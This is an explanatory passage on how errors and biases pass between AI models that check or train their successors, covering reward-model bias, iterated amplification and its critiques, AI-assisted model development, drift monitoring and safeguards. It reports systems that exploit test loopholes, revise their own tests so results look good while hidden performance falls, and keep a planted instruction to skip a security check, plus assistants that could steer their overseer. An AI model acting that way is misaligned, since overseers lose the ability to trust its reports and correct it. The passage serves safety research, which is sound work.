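An outside check can help a model correct itself without supplying the answer. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 translated a sentence about mice that used to be diabetic as one about rats that had developed diabetes. After two rounds of its own feedback, it gave its translation a perfect score, while a human rater still took off 11 points. The researchers then used feedback from a separate program that could see a correct translation but told GPT-4 only the location, type and severity of each error. After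 two rounds of this feedback, the rater took off only one point, so GPT-4 could evidently fix the errors once they were pointed out, even though it hadn't found them itself.

### How a check can pass on a bias

Random mistakes by a checker mostly slow progress, but mistakes that always favour the same kind of answer are worse. Suppose a model answers correctly 20% of the time, exploits a loophole in the tests 10% of the time, and makes ordinary errors the other 70%. The tests accept 90% of correct answers, 10% of ordinary errors, and every answer that exploits the loophole.

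| Rounds of filtering and copying | Right answer | Loophole | Ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| 1 | 51% | 29% | 20% |
| 2 | 60% | 37% | 3% |
| 5 | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| 10 | 41% | 59% | 0% |
| 20 | 20% | 80% | 0% |

The first two rounds look like a success. After that, the pass rate keeps rising while answers that use the loophole slowly replace correct ones, because the tests occasionally reject a correct answer but never one that uses the loophole.

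A bias can spread even if the checker does not favour it, as long as it occurs alongside something the checker does favour. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a model to give two kinds of answer: good ones that repeatedly mentioned "AI" and poor ones that did not. GPT-4.1 ranked the answers by quality, and a reward model was trained on its rankings. Between otherwise similar answers, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word 79.4% of the time. But the rankings did not separate the effect of quality from that of the word, so the reward model learned to favour both.

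With a version based on Llama-3.1-8B, 24.4% of single answers contained the word, compared with 78.2% when the reward model chose the best of 16. A student trained on those chosen answers would start the next round at about that higher level. In a Qwen version trained with reinforcement learning or DPO, the share rose from 19% to nearly 100%.

Replacing the reward model with four independent ones that penalized the word did not stop mentions from rising, because the good answers still contained it. When the researchers made answers with and without the word equally good, selection no longer increased the bias. They also used the biased data to train reward models for two ordinary models in which the word had no link to quality. Mentions rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other, so a checker can also pass on its own bias. The researchers deliberately planted the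 original link between the word and quality, and it is not yet known whether such links arise in ordinary training.

### Why values have fewer checks

Testing a program takes seconds, costs almost nothing, and gives the same result however the model has changed. Anyone who doubts the result can run the program. Checking a model's values, however, usually depends on someone's judgement. Human reviewers are slow and expensive, they disagree, and many share the biases that shaped the training data. A language model used in their place probably shares those biases too, and it stops being an outside check if developers retrain it along with the student.

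The consequences that could show whether a model behaved well come late. A test can show within seconds that a program crashes, but the harm from flattering someone about a business plan may take a year to appear, and nobody may trace it back to the conversation. Good behaviour is also harder to test thoroughly. A few hundred tests cover most of what a sorting program has to do, but a model's values matter most in situations that are rare or that its developers did not foresee.

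Developers can still check parts of a value judgement. They can verify the facts it rests on, such as whether mixing two cleaning products produces toxic gas. They can change a speaker's dialect or political party and see whether the verdict changes, or ask users months later whether they still approve of the advice. They can also check for drift by comparing the model against the same written constitution in every round, provided that people, not the model, judge whether it has followed the constitution.

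## What follows for iterated amplification and for models that train their successors

Human judgement is the main outside check on a model's values, but people can't reliably judge work that is too complicated for them to follow. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed iterated amplification to extend human judgement to such work. The method gives a person many copies of a model as assistants, trains a new model to imitate the whole group, and repeats the process with copies of the new model. The imitation training is a form of distillation, so each cycle can pass one model's errors to the next. AI companies now also use their models to help build later ones, a less orderly process that raises the same problem.

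### A person with many assistants

Ajeya Cotra's summary of the proposal, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, uses a personal assistant as its example. A person first trains a model to handle a client's requests as the person would. The person then asks one copy of the model to find a time for a team meeting, another to choose the lunch and a third to balance the client's budget, and combines their answers. This group costs more than a single copy and takes longer, but it makes better decisions. A new model learns to reproduce those decisions quickly, and its copies become the assistants in the next cycle. If $H$ is the person and $A_n$ the model after $n$ cycles, then

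$$A_{n+1} = \mathrm{Distil}\big(\mathrm{Amplify}(H, A_n)\big)$$

Plain self-distillation would be $A_{n+1} = \mathrm{Distil}(A_n)$, which changes nothing if the copying is perfect. In iterated amplification, the teacher is better than the student because it puts more effort into each question and the person can add information in every cycle.

The Go program AlphaGo Zero improved in a similar way. A search procedure used the program's network many times to find better moves, and the network then learned to predict those moves. But the rules of Go determine who wins, which gave the program a fixed outside check. In iterated amplification, the only standard for a good answer is how the person divides up questions and combines the results.

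The method has worked on small problems. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tried it on five tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a 64-point network, or where an item ends up after the same shuffle is repeated up to 64 times. A hand-written algorithm took the person's place and split each question into easier ones. For example, one can answer a question about forty shuffles by answering two about twenty.

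The model's answers were random at first, so the algorithm could only give good answers to questions that needed no help from the model. Once the model had learned those answers, it could help with slightly harder questions, and so on. On all five tasks, the model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, although each question took about twice as much computation. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, compared with tens of millions of correct answers for ordinary training.

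Early mistakes did not become entrenched in this experiment, even though the model trained on answers that relied on its own earlier ones. The simplest questions had a reliable source of answers, and corrections could spread from there to harder questions. But the algorithm never split a question badly or accepted a false answer because it sounded right, so the experiment can't show what happens when the person and the assistants share a misconception. Christiano and colleagues point out that it also doesn't show whether people can split real problems this way.

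For the proposal to work, the distilled model has to match the group on every kind of subquestion it will later receive as an assistant, not only on the questions users ask. It must also keep the group's good intentions without acquiring bad ones. Accurate copying passes on whatever errors the group makes, and a student that starts from weights closely related to its teacher's can pick up traits that don't appear in the teacher's answers.

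It also matters whether the student is trained to imitate the group's answers or to get high scores from the group. A commenter on Cotra's summary considers only imitation safe. A student trained to maximize its score will tend to find answers that the group overrates. Christiano and colleagues used imitation in their experiments, but they expect many important applications to use a reward learned from the group.

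### How errors add up

Splitting a question into parts creates more opportunities for error. Suppose an answer depends on ten subquestions, the model gets each one wrong 5% of the time, and a single wrong subanswer spoils the result. The combined answer is then wrong $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, of the time. If the next model faithfully learns to reproduce these combined answers, and a still harder question depends on ten of them, the answer to that question is wrong more than 99% of the time.

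Christiano's answer to this problem is *reliability amplification*, which combines several copies that usually behave well into a group that does so more dependably. *Universality and security amplification* describes many copies of one well-meaning person, each of whom feels an urge to see the world destroyed on one day in a million. Even a large group will very rarely have two such members on the same day, so the others can keep the group behaving well.

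The simplest version is a majority vote among three copies on each subquestion. If each copy is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others, the vote is wrong with probability

$$3e^2(1-e) + e^3$$

At $e = 5\%$, voting lowers the error rate per subquestion to about 0.7%, and the failure rate over ten subquestions drops from 40% to 7%. If one of the five percentage points is an error that all copies share, voting cannot remove it, and about 14% of the answers still fail.

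| Copies voting on each subquestion | All errors independent | One of the five points shared | Four of the five points shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 7% | 14% | 34% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 10% | 34% |

The last column may be more realistic for some tasks, such as Fortuna and Bertalanič's estimation problems, where most of a typical model's error was common to all its answers.

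With votes of three and fully independent errors, voting removes errors faster than the ten subquestions multiply them only if the starting error rate is below about 3.5%. Over successive cycles, a rate of 5% rises to 7%, then 13% and then 39%. A rate of 1% falls to 0.3% and then 0.03%.

Shared errors have no such threshold. If all the copies get the same 1% of subquestions wrong, the group fails on about 10% of questions after one cycle and 63% after two, however many copies vote. Only the person can stop this growth. They would have to correct at least nine out of ten shared errors to keep the rate from rising, because ten subquestions multiply a small error rate roughly tenfold. That may be realistic for arithmetic, which the person can check in another way, but not for a misconception that the person also holds.

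These figures assume that every question has one right answer. For open-ended decisions, Christiano suggested that three copies discuss the problem, each propose an action, and then vote on which proposals they approve of. Two well-meaning copies might propose different good actions, so voting helps only if the copies can recognise a good proposal. The copies also need a common plan, because a later vote can't replace a faulty copy if only that copy knew the plan.

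A situation that makes one copy misbehave may make them all misbehave. Christiano treats this as a separate problem, *security amplification*, which means making it harder to find an input that causes the whole group to fail.

### Objections and replies

In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, Stuart Armstrong has no real objection to the distillation step but doubts that it makes sense to say amplification "preserves" alignment. Whether a system acts in people's interests depends on its task and its power. A spam filter, for example, may do so only while it can't influence which messages people send. Each new model in the chain takes on harder tasks with more options, so its predecessor's good behaviour on easier tasks is weak evidence that it will behave well.

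Armstrong also warns that the assistants could come to control the person. Nobody can follow a huge project alone, so the person has to rely on the assistants' summaries and predictions. A careful selection of true facts can push someone towards almost any decision, and a bias common to all the assistants would be enough to cause this, even if they didn't conspire. The shared error from the table is more dangerous here because it also misleads the person who is supposed to catch it.

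Selection could create such a bias. Suppose the person runs several assistants and stops as soon as one produces an appealing plan. The next model then learns to produce appealing plans quickly, and Armstrong expects that a few more cycles would make it extremely good at manipulating the person. The person's taste would act like the constant push in the trait experiments, where traits grew most when each round built on the last.

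One reply to Armstrong is that the assistants don't need exactly the right values if they are *corrigible*, meaning they try to help the user and keep the user in control. A model with slightly wrong values might have a reason to resist correction, but a model that has learned corrigibility slightly wrong would probably still accept it. The commenter who made this reply concedes that corrigibility may be just as sensitive to errors as values are.

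Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that iterated amplification is doomed, and listed possible reasons in *Prize for probable problems*. Some important parts of thinking may be too big to learn safely from a person, yet impossible to split safely into smaller parts. Corrigibility may be incoherent, too hard to learn, or lost during amplification. Amplification may also magnify kinds of error that nobody can easily control.

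Wei Dai won the largest award, $5,000, for points about how hard it is to learn corrigibility in small pieces. Another winner, Eric Langlois, criticised the idea that assistants can be protected from malicious inputs if each is shown only a small part of a question. A system flexible enough to answer general questions can probably carry out almost any computation, so an attacker might get a harmful result from steps that each look innocent. William Saunders added that assistants shown less are also less able to notice the attack.

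Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, compared the group to a bureaucracy in which nobody understands the overall result. A clerk who answers letters in Chinese by following rules, without knowing the language, can't use those letters to order a favourite dish. Similarly, well-meaning assistants who each see a fragment of the work may be unable to make the whole group act well. Christiano replied that particular kinds of optimisation cause misalignment, and that the aim is to make the group more capable without using them. The two disagreed about whether people can divide difficult thinking into small enough parts.

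Yudkowsky also described a network that plays Go somewhat better if it runs for longer. We could train a new network to immediately reach the state that the old one reaches after a hundred steps, and then repeat the process. But if running the original network for longer stops improving its play at some point, its successors will stop improving there too, because they are never trained on who won. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but argued that people who did so would eventually reach good enough answers. The earlier doubts about reflection also apply here when the answers concern values.

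A perfect imitation of a good person would be as trustworthy as that person, but Yudkowsky argued that producing one would take an extremely capable model, and that an imperfect one could behave badly in ways no human could detect. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation is unrealistic and relies instead on oversight during distillation. The group training the student should be more capable than the student, so it can examine the student's internal workings as well as its answers, and search for situations in which the student would fail badly.

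Oversight of this kind could catch errors that distillation introduces, but it is less likely to catch errors that the student inherits, because most of the overseers are copies of the model that made those errors. Tan and colleagues found that a model's consistent errors became easier to detect using a different model's activations, so it may be worth including some overseers from another source.

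### Models that work on the next model

Models already do much of the work on their successors, although people still choose most of the goals. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a March 2026 poll of 130 people on the company's research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, though the company thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller.

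Whether this work passes on errors depends partly on how it is checked. Anthropic describes a test in which Claude rewrites the training code for a small model to make it run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. The test times the code and runs a fixed set of correctness checks, so a judge that overrates Claude's work can't explain the gain.

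Other figures in the same report also rely on Claude's judgement. A Claude model judged that Anthropic's engineers got what they wanted in 76% of the most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026. In another comparison, a model tried to suggest a better next step at moments when a researcher had gone off course. A second Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated the model's suggestion as better 64% of the time. At moments when the researcher's choice had been good, the figure was only about 20%. The judge therefore does not favour the model's suggestions regardless of the person's choice, though it could still share some of the model's mistakes.

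In one project, Claude-based agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They tried to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of this gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, much as SDPO's large coding gains did not fully carry over to new conditions.

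None of these figures shows how much training data the models write or grade, which would matter most for inherited errors. Models already do both in published methods. In Constitutional AI, a language model chose which of two answers was less harmful. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method in which a model writes practice tasks and marking schemes from a specification of good behaviour, then trains on its own marks. In another method, the updated model did the tasks, improved the procedure and evaluated the results, but only for two cycles.

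Errors can also pass to successors without any change to the weights. Pu and colleagues describe a system that rewrites the code and instructions of a programming agent. Researchers planted tasks that encouraged the system to skip checking that a program was connected to the right website. The system added a permanent instruction to skip the check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after more rounds of improvement on clean tasks.

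Anthropic writes that under fully automated development, models might be aligned and capable enough to find safety methods that people have missed, or the rare misalignment in current models could "compound as the models build their successors". The trait experiments suggest that misalignment could either grow or decline. A bias that affects how a model writes or grades training data could push every successor in the same direction, while one that affects only occasional answers might fade.

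People could still catch such a bias, but they have less and less time to look for it. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025, and Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. A Claude model now also reviews every proposed change, and the company estimates that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. But a Claude reviewer may miss the same mistakes that Claude missed when writing the code.

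### Measuring drift from the first model

A slow change is hard to notice if each model is compared only with the one before it. Suppose a trait rises by three points per round on a 100-point scale, and an alarm sounds if two models differ by more than ten points. Comparing each model with its predecessor would never trigger the alarm, but comparing it with the first model would trigger it in the fourth round. Comparison with the first model also helps to distinguish steady drift from noise. After ten rounds the trait has risen by 30 points, whereas random steps of three points up or down would typically leave it less than ten points from where it started.

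*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) measures drift in this way. Its index compares each new answer with the first model's answer, weighting changes in meaning (38%) and in the statistical distribution of answers (29%) most heavily, with format and vocabulary making up the rest. They tested it with Qwen3-8B on 189 problems in programming, mathematics and truthfulness, for up to 20 cycles per problem. In each cycle, the model received a prompt based on feedback about its last answer, so the experiment followed revised answers more than retrained models.

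Quality scores rose by 18.3% in programming and 16.8% in mathematics, but by only 3.8% on the truthfulness questions, which test whether models repeat popular misconceptions. All 170 violations of the researchers' rules occurred on these questions, and more than half were fabrications. Average drift stayed below the alarm threshold in all three subjects.

This is weak evidence that the monitoring works, because the researchers did not run the same process without it. They calibrated the threshold on a handful of problems, and the paper gives contradictory figures for how many tasks settled before the cycle limit (27.5% and 91.5%). The index also measures any move away from the model's first answer, whether the model is correcting a false belief or adopting one. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that measuring distance from the first model may not reveal misalignment that was already there.

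### Safeguards for a chain of successors

Starting each generation from the same early weights can prevent small changes from accumulating, as it mostly did in Roe and colleagues' preference training, but the effect is untested in the largest models. This method did not stop the gender gap in self-written biographies from growing, and it can't remove a trait already present in the early weights.

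A fresh start must reset more than the model's weights. The insecure programming agent passed on its fault through written instructions, and a biased grader could pass on its bias through the grades it gives. Pu and colleagues describe a method for driving and robot navigation that restarts the student from a common base but keeps using the revised judge, which people recalibrate with selected feedback. Without that feedback, the judge could carry a bias from one generation to the next even though no student inherits another's weights.

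Developers also need tests that the model can't rewrite. In one study in the survey, a system revised both its behaviour and its own tests. Its results on those tests still looked good while its performance on hidden, external tests got worse. Accepting changes only if they passed external tests reduced the damage. In another study, an evaluator developed alongside the skills it judged. When the researchers removed its fixed reference points, one of its measures passed almost everything.

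Even a fixed test that accepts each harmful update only 5% of the time has a 64% chance of accepting at least one out of twenty. One remedy in the survey is to divide a total error allowance among all the updates. For example, a developer could allow a 2.5% chance of error for the first update, 1.25% for the second, and keep halving it for each update after that. The total would stay below 5% however many updates there were, but later updates would need more and more evidence to pass.

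A test also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because the system can learn its weaknesses. Developers can slow this by revealing only whether an update passed, not its score, and by keeping some tests out of the loop. These precautions matter most when a test has a loophole, since repeated filtering can make answers that exploit it more common than correct ones.

The results on refusals are a good reason to compare every generation with the first. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments, models stopped refusing most harmful requests while their scores on ordinary tasks held up. Testing the first and latest models on a fixed set of harmful requests would have exposed the change. Specific tests like this are more informative than a general index of drift because they show whether the change is for the worse. The same grader should mark both models' answers at the same time, since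 a grader that has become more lenient could hide a decline.

One method in the survey builds this comparison into training. It accepts a safety update only if the new model's helpfulness and instruction-following meet a standard set relative to the initial model. The researchers tested it on four models, but for at most three accepted rounds each.

Training each student on answers from several independently trained teachers addresses a different problem, the accidental errors of a single training run. Suppose the 5% error rate from the earlier example consists of one percentage point that varies between samples, two that are peculiar to the training run, and two that every run shares. The group still fails 34% of the time when three copies of one model vote, compared with 21% when three separately trained models vote. Adding more models could lower this to about 18%, and removing the rest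 would require information from outside these runs.

Using teachers with different starting weights should also make a student less likely to pick up a trait hidden in harmless-looking text. But training a large model several times is very expensive, and none of the studies described here tested this safeguard over a chain of large models. Using models from other companies is a cheaper way to add variety, though they share many errors too.

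Tests of self-improving systems are still short. The tests that Pu and colleagues compare in their survey include one with 15 rounds of self-editing, one with two cycles of training and one with 100 rounds of search. They also cite a review of 114 studies. In 26 of these, researchers claimed to have improved the improvement procedure itself, but only four of the 26 compared the old and new procedures from the same starting point with the same budget. Researchers could test each safeguard by training a longer chain of models with and without it and measuring the same traits and misconceptions in every generation.
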